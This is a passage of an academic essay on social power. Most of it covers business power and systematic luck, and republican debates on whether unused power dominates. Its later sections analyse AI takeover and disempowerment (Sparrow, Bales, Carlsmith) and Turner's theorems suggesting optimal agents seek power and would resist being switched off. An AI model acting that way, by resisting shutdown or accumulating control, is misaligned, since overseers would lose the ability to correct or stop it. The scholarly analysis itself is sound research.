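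Dowding allows that capitalists may be powerful as well, and he proposes a test. When someone challenges their interests, they will be able to respond if they are powerful, but not if they are merely lucky. He also grants that politicians may hold back partly because they fear that businessmen would intervene. He claims only that the successes of business don't prove that it is strong, not that it is weak. In an interview with Zan Boag, he similarly said that some people who are called powerful because they "get all these things" have very few resources and are merely lucky.

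Bad luck can be systematic too. A large group may fail to get something all its members want because each would rather leave the work to the others. Dowding thinks the residents of Gary had a problem of this kind. A town that controls pollution on its own may lose jobs to towns that don't, so the controls would have to cover the whole country, and perhaps the whole world if foreign steelmakers took advantage. Dowding warns against the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, somebody powerful must be stopping them.

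Similarly, a country that keeps its tax rate on profits while its neighbours cut theirs may lose investment, but if they all kept their rates, firms would have nowhere cheaper to go. Firms benefit from the countries' failure to agree, even if the firms did nothing to cause it.

### Where the luck comes from

Lukes and Haglund argue that luck explains nothing. The word means either chance or fortune, and they think adding "systematic" stretches it too far. They argue that appealing to chance, fate or God to explain why some people stay rich and others stay poor is only a way of declining to explain it.

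Dowding could, however, drop the term "systematic luck" and keep his explanation. The tax stays low because of the electoral timetable and because jobs depend on private investment. The term adds only that firms benefit from these conditions without acting. A farmer whose land lies below a reliable spring is lucky in the same sense, but his luck doesn't explain where the water comes from.

Unlike a spring, though, an economy is partly the result of political decisions, and Lukes and Haglund's argument is stronger on this point. They compare Scandinavia with countries that lack its social democratic history. All capitalist countries need investment and face foreign competition, but incomes and welfare provision differ a great deal between them, so governments must have had some choice about how much power to leave to business. Lukes and Haglund think that talk of luck hides these choices and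 makes inequality look as if nobody chose it.

They also doubt that groups fail to organise only because organising is hard (the "collective action problem"). American workers have trouble forming unions partly because companies face mild penalties for breaking labour law. In the early 1980s President Reagan broke a strike by air traffic controllers. In the American South, racist attitudes kept striking white miners from joining with black miners, which helped the mining companies whether or not they had planned it.

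Firms may therefore have used power in the past to arrange the conditions that now favour them. Hindmoor and McGeechan (2013) raise this possibility in the subtitle of *Luck, Systematic Luck and Business Power*, where they ask whether business is "trying hard to get what it wants without trying". Historians can investigate this question by finding out who pressed for a law and who opposed it.

But the past use of power does not show that today's beneficiaries have any. Suppose that a country's steelmakers won a tax exemption in 1950, when they employed half a million people, and that only two small firms are left. These firms still pay no tax because their predecessors were powerful. If a finance minister decided to abolish the exemption, they might be unable to stop her.

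Lukes and Haglund also object that Dowding ties power to intention and positive action. As they read him, people have power only if they try to get something and succeed. This seems unfair, because Dowding defines power by what would happen if the actor acted, so a firm that never does anything can still have a lot of it. They are right that people can also show power by declining to act, and they mention that the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto agreement on climate change. Dowding could accept this too, since being able to refuse is also an ability.

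The point about intention is harder to answer, because Dowding's social power requires the ability to change incentives deliberately. An investor who moves her money may put hundreds of strangers out of work without knowing that they exist, and Lukes and Haglund ask whether her power stops at the limits of her foresight. One can reply for Dowding that the investor could have found out and then used the same decision as a threat. That reply works for a single large investor but not for ten thousand small ones, none of whom could frighten a government alone, even though it might well fear what they would all do.

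In a later exchange, Lukes summed up the dispute over why dominated people seem to accept their domination. Dowding appeals to luck, while Lukes thinks the answer is probably power, which he says can be most effective when it is hardest to observe. That may be true, but anyone who suspects such power in a particular case still has to show how it works.

### Voters, customers and investors

Barry introduced the word "luck" into the debate and did not object to it, but he argues that Dowding's reasons for denying power to capitalists would also count against power that most people accept. *Capitalists rule ok?* (2002) compares three relationships. Most people believe that voters have power over the politicians they elect and that consumers have power over producers. Barry argues that any analysis of power that allows for both must also give power over government to those who own or control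 capital, even if we never observe them doing anything.

A bakery that lets its bread go stale will lose customers. The customers don't plan a boycott, and most have no wish to punish the baker, but he keeps his bread fresh because he knows they would go elsewhere. Likewise, a party drops an unpopular policy before an election even though no particular voter has threatened it. If uncoordinated decisions can give customers and voters power, it is hard to see why they can't do the same for firms deciding where to invest.

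In *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, Dowding (2003) replied that there may be several equally good ways to define power, but that his definitions produce fewer anomalies than Barry's and give empirical research a better foundation. He continued to defend the concepts of luck and systematic luck. In his rejoinder, *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, Barry (2003) noted that Dowding accepts that voters collectively have power over governments, which Barry found ironic because he considered this by far the most doubtful of the three cases. He thought that only arbitrary limits on the concept of power could exclude capitalists, and he called the belief that consumers and voters have power but capitalists do not an ideology that protects those who benefit from it.

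One way to separate voters from capitalists is by intention. Someone who votes against a government generally means to help remove it, whereas a manager who cancels a factory is usually thinking about costs. The distinction isn't arbitrary, but consumers mostly want better bread, so anyone who relies on it has to say that the baker's customers have no power over him either. That position is consistent, because Barry's argument shows only that the cases must be treated alike. Somebody could deny power in all of them, though few people who praise markets for putting the customer in charge would want to.

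The two men also disagreed about resources. Dowding officially defined them as the means of making other people better or worse off, but he granted that people who have such means do not always have the power one would expect. For example, shareholders who could ruin a government by acting together might be unable to organise. Barry concluded that "power" must then mean the ability to get people to do things or refrain from doing them, as he had proposed. He complained that Dowding hid this by counting whatever else people need for power, such as the ability to organise, as another resource.

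By 2021 the gap between Barry and Dowding had perhaps narrowed. Barry could have accepted the title of Dowding's reply to his later critics, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, as a description of capitalists. Dowding still held that powerlessness depends on collective action problems. He also distinguished power in use, which we identify by the change it brings about, from the power that agents hold, which we identify by their resources. On that view, a challenge helps an investigator find out whether business is powerful, but it isn't necessary.

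### When governments did challenge business

In 2010 the Australian prime minister, Kevin Rudd, proposed a tax on the very high profits that mining companies were making from Chinese demand. Bell and Hindmoor recount in *Business Politics is Usually About Attempts to Exert Influence Rather Than Power* (2024) how the companies, including BHP and Rio Tinto, fought the tax with an aggressive advertising campaign. Public support slumped, Rudd's party replaced him with Julia Gillard, and she weakened the tax. The miners were powerful by Dowding's test. But their success was partly due to the large number of marginal seats in Queensland, a mining state, so it doesn't follow that Australian shopkeepers or banks have the same power.

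Telstra, a large Australian telecommunications company, did much worse. From 2005 it fought the federal government over a national broadband network, under a combative American chief executive. He "crashed and burned", according to a lobbyist whom Bell and Hindmoor interviewed.

Culpepper and Reinke found that American banks were vulnerable when they negotiated with the government over the 2008 bank rescue, though many people took the rescue as proof that large banks dominated the political system. The banks couldn't defy regulators because their future income depended on the American market. In Britain, the government wanted to put new capital into the whole industry, but one large bank wrecked the plan. It could do this because it earned most of its revenue abroad. We couldn't infer this difference in the banks' power just from knowing that both countries had rescued their banks.

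Governments tend to avoid fights they expect to lose, so even a long list of fights could make business look weaker than it is. To see what happens when there is no fight, Bell and Hindmoor also interviewed 25 people who handled government relations for large Australian firms. Drawing on Dowding, they define influence as sincere persuasion and count threats, offers and manipulation as power. The lobbyists said they relied almost entirely on persuasion. They tried to earn ministers' trust over many years and to tie their arguments to the public interest, and one compared going public to pressing the nuclear button. Another said that a business with power over government probably wouldn't need to lobby.

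These interviews are good evidence that Australian lobbyists seldom make threats, but weaker evidence about what the firms could do or why ministers agreed with them. A minister who remembers what happened to Rudd may listen more carefully to a mining company, however polite its lobbyist is. Bell and Hindmoor acknowledge that a government may imagine a future attack that nobody has threatened, and that if it takes the danger seriously enough, its response might count as an expression of business power.

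### A tax cut that nobody asked for

Suppose a government cuts its tax on profits from 25 to 20 per cent, though no firm or lobbyist had mentioned the subject. The firms gain the same amount whatever the reason for the cut.

Perhaps the ministers like business and believe that low taxes make the whole country richer, so they would have cut the rate even if they had been sure that every firm would stay and invest as before. The firms were then lucky, but we don't yet know whether they were also powerful. That depends on whether they could defeat a newly elected government that wanted the 25 per cent rate back, as the miners defeated Rudd. If they could, they had that power all along and didn't need it while sympathetic ministers were in office; otherwise, they were only lucky. Lukes and Haglund would also want to know how the ministers came to like low taxes, since years of one-sided newspaper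 coverage might have influenced them.

Now suppose the ministers wanted to keep the 25 per cent rate and spend the money on hospitals, but cut the tax because they expected firms to move production abroad and unemployment to rise before the election. This looks much more like power, because the ministers would have acted differently if they had thought the firms would stay. But they may have been mistaken. If most of the tax came from mines and power stations, which can't move, the firms had no power to leave and were lucky that the Treasury's forecast was wrong. A bad forecast could therefore give firms a reputation for power by luck, although Lukes and Haglund deny that people stumble upon such reputations.

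If the forecast was right, we still need to know how the damage would have happened. The heads of three large companies might have been able to close their plants together until the government gave in. Dowding, Barry and Lukes would all call that power, even if the company heads had never discussed it. Alternatively, thousands of firms might each have found that a few projects no longer paid at 25 per cent. None of them could have organised a boycott, and none would have cared whether the government fell. Barry would say these firms collectively had power over the government. Dowding would call them systematically lucky if they could not, separately or together, deliberately change the government's incentives, because his definition of social power requires that ability.

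These descriptions differ mostly on matters of fact. Cabinet papers may show whether the ministers would have cut the tax anyway. Economists can estimate how far investment fell after earlier tax rises, and a company's accounts may show how easily it could move. Historians can find out whether firms helped write the rules that make moving easy. But Barry and Dowding could agree on all these facts about the thousands of separate firms and still disagree about whether to call the result power.

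Whether this is called power or luck matters somewhat, because people tend to hold the powerful responsible and excuse the lucky. But the remedy depends on the facts. A law against threatening ministers might restrain the heads of the three companies, but it would do nothing about thousands of firms that never threaten anyone. An agreement among countries to keep their rates at 25 per cent would help in both cases, because firms would have fewer places to move to.

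The tax cut is compatible with all of these possibilities, as a series of ten tax cuts would be. A record of favourable outcomes therefore does not show whether business has power over a government. Even firms that have won for thirty years under friendly ministers may not know how they would do against hostile ones.

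## A master who never interferes: does unused power wrong anyone?

Suppose a slave has a kind master who lets him choose his work, marry and travel. The law allows the master to whip or sell him at any time, but the master has never done either and has no wish to. Both sides of the debate accept that the master has this power, but they disagree about whether it makes the slave unfree while it goes unused.

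Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican theory of freedom, which is named after the Roman republic, thinks power can wrong people even when it is unused. In an interview with Persuasion, he said the Romans thought having a master was what made a person unfree, and that their standard example was the slave of a kindly master. Pettit (2026) maintains this view in *Domination and Subordination*, writing that the slave lacked freedom "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them".

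### The doorkeeper

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit builds his argument by correcting two older theories. Thomas Hobbes held that a person is unfree only if something stops him from doing what he wants to do. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison, which is absurd. He concluded that all of a person's options matter, including those he doesn't want. In his metaphor, every door must be open, not only the one the person pushes.

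Pettit then imagines that every door is open but a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes. Anyone who walks through does so only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this "standby control" and concludes that a free choice needs open doors and no doorkeeper. Otherwise people could free themselves by charming the doorkeeper, and Pettit says nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet" (quoted in Simpson 2017, *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*).

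The comparison with the prisoner is imperfect because charming a doorkeeper makes him less likely to shut the door, whereas learning to like a cell does not unlock it. Pettit's opponents think this difference matters a great deal.

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define a person as free to do something or not to do it to the extent that nobody else has "the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in that choice. Interference includes physical force, penalties, threats and deception. People who are subject to such an ability suffer domination.

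The word "uncontrolled" matters because some interference happens on a person's own terms. In an example Simpson describes, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes without dominating him. She would dominate him if she kept the key because she had decided on her own that he drank too much.

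Pettit argues that the check on a powerful person must come from outside that person's will. A master's kindness doesn't count, and neither does his sincere belief that interfering would be wrong, since he might still interfere out of weakness or malice. Pettit makes an exception for inner obstacles that leave a person unable to interfere, as a phobia might, much as Braham and Holler did when they measured voting power. Outside protection can never be total, so he proposes an "eyeball test," under which people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without reason to fear or defer to them because of what those others could do.

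### Having the power and abusing it

Other philosophers think that power dominates only when it is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes some of their examples. A nurse who would never harm a patient could still infect a wound instead of cleaning it, and a very persuasive person could talk the gullible out of their savings. If being able to interfere is enough for domination, nearly everyone dominates somebody. Marilyn Friedman therefore proposed to count only actual or attempted interference as domination. Another critic asks whether Europeans would have dominated the Americas if Columbus had sailed along the coast and gone home.

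Friedman can agree that the nurse has the power to infect the wound and deny only that having it dominates the patient, so she does not commit the exercise fallacy. But her proposal has the awkward result that a husband does not dominate a wife who avoids his violence by constantly humouring him. He does not interfere with her, and if he never has to threaten her, he does not attempt to either.

A better answer to the nurse example is that a nurse who harmed her patient would lose her job and probably go to prison, whereas the law would protect a master who harmed his slave. If "power" here means what someone can do without being punished, the master has a power over the slave that the nurse lacks over her patient, whatever their characters. This also explains why laws against domestic violence can reduce domination even in homes where nobody is violent.

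Even if the slave is unfree, we still have to ask who wrongs him. A master can usually free his slave, so he is responsible for keeping the power even if he never uses it. A man who is much stronger than his neighbours can't give his strength away, so it would be odd to say that he wrongs them by having it. A husband in nineteenth-century England or America falls between these cases, because he could treat his wife as an equal but could not repeal the laws that gave him power over her. Lovett and Pettit also hold other people responsible, for example employers whose refusal to hire women made women more dependent on marriage, and northerners who helped enforce the Fugitive Slave Act, so a slave may have a complaint against people who never met him.

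### A 2 per cent risk

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold a rival view, that unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that it makes interference more likely. They start from a narrow idea of what makes someone unfree to do a particular thing. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) says that a person is unfree to do something only if other people have made it impossible. On this view, if a man's neighbour opens a door in the garden wall but credibly threatens to kill him if he goes through it, the man is still free to enter the garden.

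This makes more sense when we consider combinations of actions. A person may be free to enter the garden and free to go home for dinner, but not free to do both. Similarly, a slave who escapes punishment only by flattering his master can speak his mind today or visit his family tomorrow, but not both, because his master will lock him up if he speaks his mind. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, explain that such a slave is less free than he would otherwise be, even if the master never touches him. So it is unfair to object that, on this view, only actual obstruction reduces freedom.

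Probability comes in because nobody can be certain what other people will do. On this view, a possible interference counts in proportion to how likely it would be if the person tried to do the thing in question. Suppose a woman has ten options, and for each there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody would block it if she tried. If the risks are independent, the probability that all ten stay open is:

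0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

If her master is certain never to interfere, there is no chance that he will stop her, whichever option she chooses. So his power takes away none of her freedom, although he could stop her at any moment.

With a real master the risks would hardly be independent. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that he turns cruel and blocks all ten options. The probability that all ten stay open is then 0.98, which looks better than the 0.82 for independent risks. But she also has a 2 per cent chance of losing all ten, which would almost never happen with independent risks. On average 9.8 options stay open in either case. Carter and Kramer's approach can take account of both kinds of risk, but none of these figures describes her position on its own.

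Republicans also care about probability, but about a different one. The chance that a powerful person interferes is roughly the product of two others:

P(interferes) = P(wants to interfere) × P(succeeds if he wants to)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a kindly master will want to stop his slave from travelling, and that he would certainly succeed. The chance that he interferes is then 0.001. A free woman has a hostile neighbour who has a 0.1 chance of wanting to stop her, but the police would defeat him 99 times in 100, so the chance that he interferes is 0.1 × 0.01, which is also 0.001. Carter and Kramer have to say that these two people are equally free to travel, as far as these threats go. Lovett and Pettit would say that the woman is much freer, because they want protection to be as reliable as possible in each situation, "regardless of the probability of that scenario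 itself", and the slave has no protection if his master wants to stop him.

Pettit asks what the slave could do no matter what the master wanted, while Carter and Kramer ask how likely the slave is to succeed given the master he actually has. The disagreement over voting power is also about whether to take people's actual preferences into account.

According to Carter and Shnayderman, liberals reply that a dominated person who is extremely unlikely to suffer interference is highly unrealistic. If such a person existed, he would have no reason to live in fear, and they see no other reason to call him unfree. The reply is convincing about real masters. A kind master may die or go bankrupt, and his heirs or creditors may sell the slave, so the risk of interference is never close to zero. Kramer adds that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop people from accumulating the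 power to oppress. In practice, both theories condemn slavery and recommend many of the same laws.

Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether the theories agree because they describe the same thing or because two different things usually occur together. The case of a perfectly reliable master suggests that they are different things, since his slave is as secure as anyone could want to be and still has a master.

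The slave's remaining complaint may not be about unused power. In most slave societies he could not own property securely or bring a case against his master in court. These disadvantages affect him every day, however kind the master is. Dorothea Gädeke, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, thinks domination is essentially this kind of unequal standing. She imagines a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slave-owner. For a few minutes the robber can do what he likes to his victim, but he is still plausibly the dominated one, because the law treats him as property. If the kindly master's slave had full legal standing and only the master's unused power remained, it would be much harder to say what the slave had lost.

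### Three kind masters

Thomas Simpson argues that if being at another person's mercy is enough to make someone unfree, nobody could ever be free. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, but none alone. One is willing to do so and the other two are kind. The slave is plainly dominated, because he depends on both kind masters not changing their minds. If all three were kind, two would have to change their minds before he was overpowered, but it would still be sensible for him to keep them all happy, and only their good will would restrain them.

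Simpson's other example is a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that the upper castes also use. Within living memory, mobs lynched Dalits for this. Suppose that every villager has come to reject the caste system, and the Dalit now draws water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' convictions hold them back, and Pettit says that convictions don't count. But anyone who lives among others is surrounded by people who could overpower him if they joined forces. Keith Dowding called this the "coalition problem" in 2011.

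Pettit can't simply reply that a crowd has no power until it organises. He holds that citizens are free under a government only if they could rise up against it, yet most citizens are not organised for a revolt. Simpson argues that if they have this power, they must also have the power to gang up on any individual. He compares them to holiday-makers on a beach, who can rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain even if nobody has linked arms yet.

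In their reply, Lovett and Pettit describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could successfully attack her together, but none could do it alone. Suppose that two of them, strangers to each other, both want to. They still can't, because neither knows what the other wants and they have no plan for where to meet. Asking around for an accomplice would be risky. Lovett and Pettit conclude that people have a power as a team only if, were they to share a wish, they would know that they shared it and have some way to act on it. They call such a group a "capable team".

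The white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century could be a capable team. Each knew that if anyone told a Black customer to leave, the others would help throw him out. They dominated him even if they all went on drinking their coffee. Citizens can be a capable team against a government in the same way, if everyone knows that people who protest against abuses will find support, though that knowledge wouldn't help them attack a random jogger.

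This answer seems good for strangers in a park, but it works less well for the three kind masters, who presumably know one another and could agree on a plan in minutes. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave might have good reason to fear such masters and defer to them, but they say he is not yet dominated, because he fears the probability that the masters will form a team. So a group's good will, unlike a single master's, can keep a person undominated as long as it keeps the group from organising. This difference may not comfort a slave who has to please three masters instead of one. In a later book, Lovett partly addressed the problem by including groups that are just about to solve their coordination problems among those that can dominate.

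Carter and Shnayderman raise a similar objection about the state. It is always possible that some group will seize the government and do whatever it likes to everyone. Republicans can reply that this possibility is too remote to count, but they then need a measure of remoteness other than probability. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks that republican freedom might be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague to settle the question.

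### A friendly machine that could take over

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said in 1970 that if computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and might, with luck, become their pets. Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to this prospect in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). Many researchers hope to ensure that an AI far more intelligent than people would care about human welfare, but Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even if this worked. He reasons that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can check it, in the end by overthrowing it, and nobody could overthrow such a machine.

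Sparrow considers an AI guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He thinks people would still be unfree, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Only a machine incapable of wanting to harm them would leave them free, and he doubts that anyone could build one or that it would count as a genuine agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers the second doubt by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. But it is hard to see how anyone would distinguish a machine that never wants to interfere from one that can't want to. Pettit separates a person's convictions from their phobias by whether the person could overcome them, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent test would be for a machine whose wants all come from its design and training.

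Luck accepts that a friendly AI would dominate people but denies that this has to be bad. Sparrow's reasoning implies that people should also hope there is no God, however good, since God could interfere with anyone at will. Luck then imagines a corrupt future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation. An AI that can never act against human interests would let this happen, while one that can would stop it. Luck prefers the second AI and concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which leaves room for a ruler who would interfere only when it was right.

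The example supports having an AI that would use its power in an emergency. Such an AI might be worth having even if the emergency never came, just as a lifeguard is worth having on a day when nobody needs rescuing. But Luck's argument doesn't support having an AI that would never intervene, whatever happened. Its power wouldn't protect anyone, and on the republican view it would still make people unfree.

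Whether such an AI would have disempowered humanity depends on what disempowerment means. Bales distinguishes three senses in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach's power over a team is legitimate because the players agree to it and the coach uses it for their benefit. Incapacitation is people's loss of the ability to build good lives for themselves, for instance by getting food and shelter and forming friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops.

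Suppose an AI has gained control of enough weapons and power stations to overrule any government, but has never done so. Bales thinks that AI systems with this much power would plausibly dominate people "in the potential sense", even if they never exerted control. He allows an exception, since AI systems might set up institutions to restrain one another. He regards the claim about potential domination as relatively clear and spends most of his paper on domination that AI systems actively exercise.

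The idle AI would not incapacitate anyone by leaving its power unused, but it might have incapacitated people while gaining that power. If it took over farmland and fuel that people needed, they would be worse off whether or not it ever gave an order. But as Bales points out, one party can gain the power to do things without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and makes other people more able to live as they wish. Much therefore depends on how the AI gained its power.

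Disenfranchisement is the hardest of the three to judge. If people go on passing laws and founding companies as before, they still shape civilisation, so the AI has not disenfranchised them. But they might behave as the council in Gary did. A parliament that dropped every bill it thought the AI might dislike would have lost much of its influence, though the AI had done nothing and might not even have objected. This could not happen if nobody knew about the AI's power, but on Pettit's view people would be just as unfree.

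An AI that leaves people alone is less far-fetched than a perfectly reliable slave-owner. Bales suggests that any system strong enough to overpower humanity might have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger, so it would have no reason to order people about. It would leave them alone out of indifference rather than kindness, and he warns that it might still change the world in ways that harmed them.

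People could also lose their influence without having a master. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI gradually replaces human labour and thinking, voting and consumer choice may lose their influence over the economy and the state, without any sudden takeover. People would then be disenfranchised even if no AI system had set out to rule anyone. The idle AI, by contrast, would dominate people who still ran their own affairs.

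These differences affect the argument that AI systems would seek power and so cause a catastrophe. In Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad examines, one step is that AI systems completely disempower humanity, and a separate step is that this would be an existential catastrophe. An AI that never used its power might still completely disempower humanity in the republican sense, but the second step would be much harder to defend, since people's lives could go on as before. Sparrow would call the loss of freedom disastrous in itself. Carter and Kramer would ask how likely the AI was to change its behaviour, and people who could no longer switch it off could only hope that a change was unlikely.

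## A simulated agent that keeps its options open: formal accounts of seeking power

Much of the argument that AI systems would seek power rests on examples like Omohundro's chess robot, and it is hard to tell how far an example generalises. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a general result. They put an idealised agent in a simple artificial world, defined its power with a formula, and showed that under certain conditions, for most goals it might have, the agent does best by going where it has more power. They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, which they call the dispositional view, so their formula should measure what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it.

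### States, rewards and a formula

The world in the model has a limited number of states, such as the squares of a board or the screens of a video game. At each step the agent takes an action. The current state and that action determine the next state, or the probabilities of several next states, regardless of how the agent reached the current state. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process.

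A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. At each step, forever, the agent receives the number for its current state as its reward. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ (gamma). If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. An agent with γ close to 1 discounts the future very little.

For a goal R, the optimal value of a state s, written V*(s), is the largest discounted total that an agent starting there could collect. The POWER of the state, which Turner and colleagues write in capitals, is based on the average of this value over many goals:

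POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front turns a total into an amount per step, since totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1. An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. This definition varies what the agent itself wants, whereas Dowding's varies what everyone else wants.

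### A junction with three exits

Suppose we draw a reward for each state independently, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. An agent in a dead end stays there forever. If the reward there is r, the agent collects r + γr + γ²r + ..., which adds up to r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so a dead end has a POWER of 1/2.

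From a junction, the agent can enter any of three dead ends, A, B and C, and it does best by entering the one with the highest reward. The same calculation gives the junction a POWER of 3/4, the average value of the largest of three random rewards. In general, the largest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so two exits would give a POWER of 2/3 and ten would give 10/11.

Suppose the agent starts at a fork, where one road leads to the junction and the other to a rival dead end, D. Per step, the road to D is worth D's reward. The road to the junction is worth (1 − γ) times the junction's own reward plus γ times the best reward among A, B and C. Because D's reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance that it is lower than this second amount is just the average of that amount:

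P(the junction is better) = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

If γ is 0.1, the agent gives almost all the weight to its next stop, and the junction is better for 52.5 per cent of goals. If γ is 0.99, the agent gives most of the weight to where it ends up, and the junction is better for nearly 75 per cent of goals, because three of the four possible destinations lie beyond it.

### The exits that the agent will not use

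Suppose one particular goal assigns rewards of 0.2 to A, 0.9 to B, 0.4 to C and 0.7 to D. An agent that discounts future rewards very little goes to the junction, enters B and stays there. Blocking A and C before it set out would not change its route or its rewards, but would lower the junction's POWER from 3/4 to 1/2, the same as D's.

An agent with a fixed goal in a known world therefore goes to the junction to reach one exit and gains nothing from the others. Similarly, a traveller might change trains at a large station only because her connecting train leaves from there. The station's other platforms help explain why so many travellers pass through it, but they aren't her reason for going. Someone who didn't know her destination would still be wise to look for her there. The theorem can likewise help an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal guess its route, but it doesn't show that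 the agent values having options.

The other exits become valuable if the agent can't learn any of the rewards until it has left the fork. It should then take the road to the junction every time, rather than three times in four, because it can expect a long-run reward of about 3/4 there and only 1/2 at D. It will still use only one exit, but having three to choose from raises the reward it can expect.

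Insurance works in the same way. Suppose a backup power supply costs 4, there is a 0.1 chance that its owner will need it, and it would then save 100. The expected gain from buying it is:

0.1 × 100 − 4 = 6

Buying the backup was sensible even though, nine times out of ten, it will sit idle until the owner throws it away. If the owner had known that the mains supply would never fail, buying it would have wasted 4. Unlike the agent heading for B, an agent that buys a backup aims to have an option.

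Other people's reactions can make an unused option valuable even without uncertainty. A country might keep an army that it is sure it will never use, because its neighbours would invade if it had none. This reason for wanting options doesn't arise in the junction example, because nobody there reacts to which exits are open.

### What "most goals" means

The three-quarters figure depends on how the rewards are drawn. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by starting from any goal and shuffling its rewards among the states. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 to the four dead ends. The 0.9 lands on D in 6 of them and beyond the junction in the other 18. If the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, the junction is the better choice in those 18.

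The general proof works by pairing goals. For any goal that makes D the best destination, swapping D's reward with A's gives a goal for which the agent should go to the junction. Each goal that favours D has its own partner of this kind, so the goals that favour D can't outnumber those that favour the junction. The same reasoning works in larger worlds if one region contains a copy of everything that another offers and the layout meets some further conditions.

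The best-known illustration from Turner and colleagues is Pac-Man. If the player runs into a ghost, the game ends and the screen never changes again, whereas a player who turns away can still reach thousands of different final situations. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to screens, most of which look nothing like the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues treat switching off a machine as the same kind of dead end, and infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

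This result covers only agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can see completely, while trained systems rarely behave optimally and most real tasks hide some information. The paper states that the result does not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. It conjectures, but does not prove, that agents that discount future rewards very little would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

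The definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that agents do best by seeking it. Turner and colleagues describe a world in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of goals, because the extra option is a detour for most of them. A commuter faces a similar choice if a central station serves three towns but a direct road reaches two of them sooner. If she is equally likely to be going to any of the three, the road is better two times in three.

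In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent behave optimally and considered any procedure whose choice depends on some setting. For example, a procedure might take a number from 1 to 6 and choose A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It isn't maximising anything, but replacing the 1 with any other number changes its choice from A to B, so most settings lead to B. They call such a procedure retargetable, unlike one that chooses A whatever the number. When B is a larger set of outcomes than A, such as everything an agent can do if it stays alive, retargetable procedures tend to choose an outcome from B.

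Turner had become much less confident that the original theorems mattered. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that had presented the early results. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to make AI systems do what people want). He mainly objected that it gave an unrealistic picture of rewards. In practice, developers use rewards to adjust a system during training, and the trained system need not have those rewards as its goal.

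### How luck gets into POWER

A dead end has a POWER of 1/2 even though an agent there can't do anything. That 1/2 is all luck in Barry's sense, like Luxembourg's success in the Council of Ministers. The junction's POWER of 3/4 includes the same 1/2, and only the remaining 1/4 comes from having a choice.

This does no harm when we compare states whose exits are equally good on average, because the luck cancels out, but otherwise it matters a good deal. Turner and colleagues point out that if every goal we consider rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. A permanently switched-off agent would then count as maximally powerful just because its goal is met. Shuffling the rewards partly fixes this, since most shuffles put the reward somewhere else.

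The formula also counts luck as power, because it assumes that the agent always knows the best thing to do. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. A perfect player would pick the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that an ordinary player has the power to win. Kenny's hopeless darts player is in the same position.

They suggest replacing the best possible behaviour with the best that the agent knows about. Suppose the agent can go left, to a place with two exits that are easy to find, or right, to a place with three. On the right there is an astronomical number of possible actions. Exactly one leads to the first exit, exactly one to the second, and all the rest to the third. By the original formula, going right gives more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that has explored for any realistic length of time will have found only one exit on the right, so in practice it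 has 1/2 there and 2/3 on the left, and it should go left until it learns more.

The revised measure is closer to what people usually mean by an ability. It also implies that an agent can gain power by learning, even if nothing else in the world changes. For example, an accountant who has a locksmith's tools but doesn't know how to use them gains power when someone teaches him to pick locks.

### Power as a wider choice

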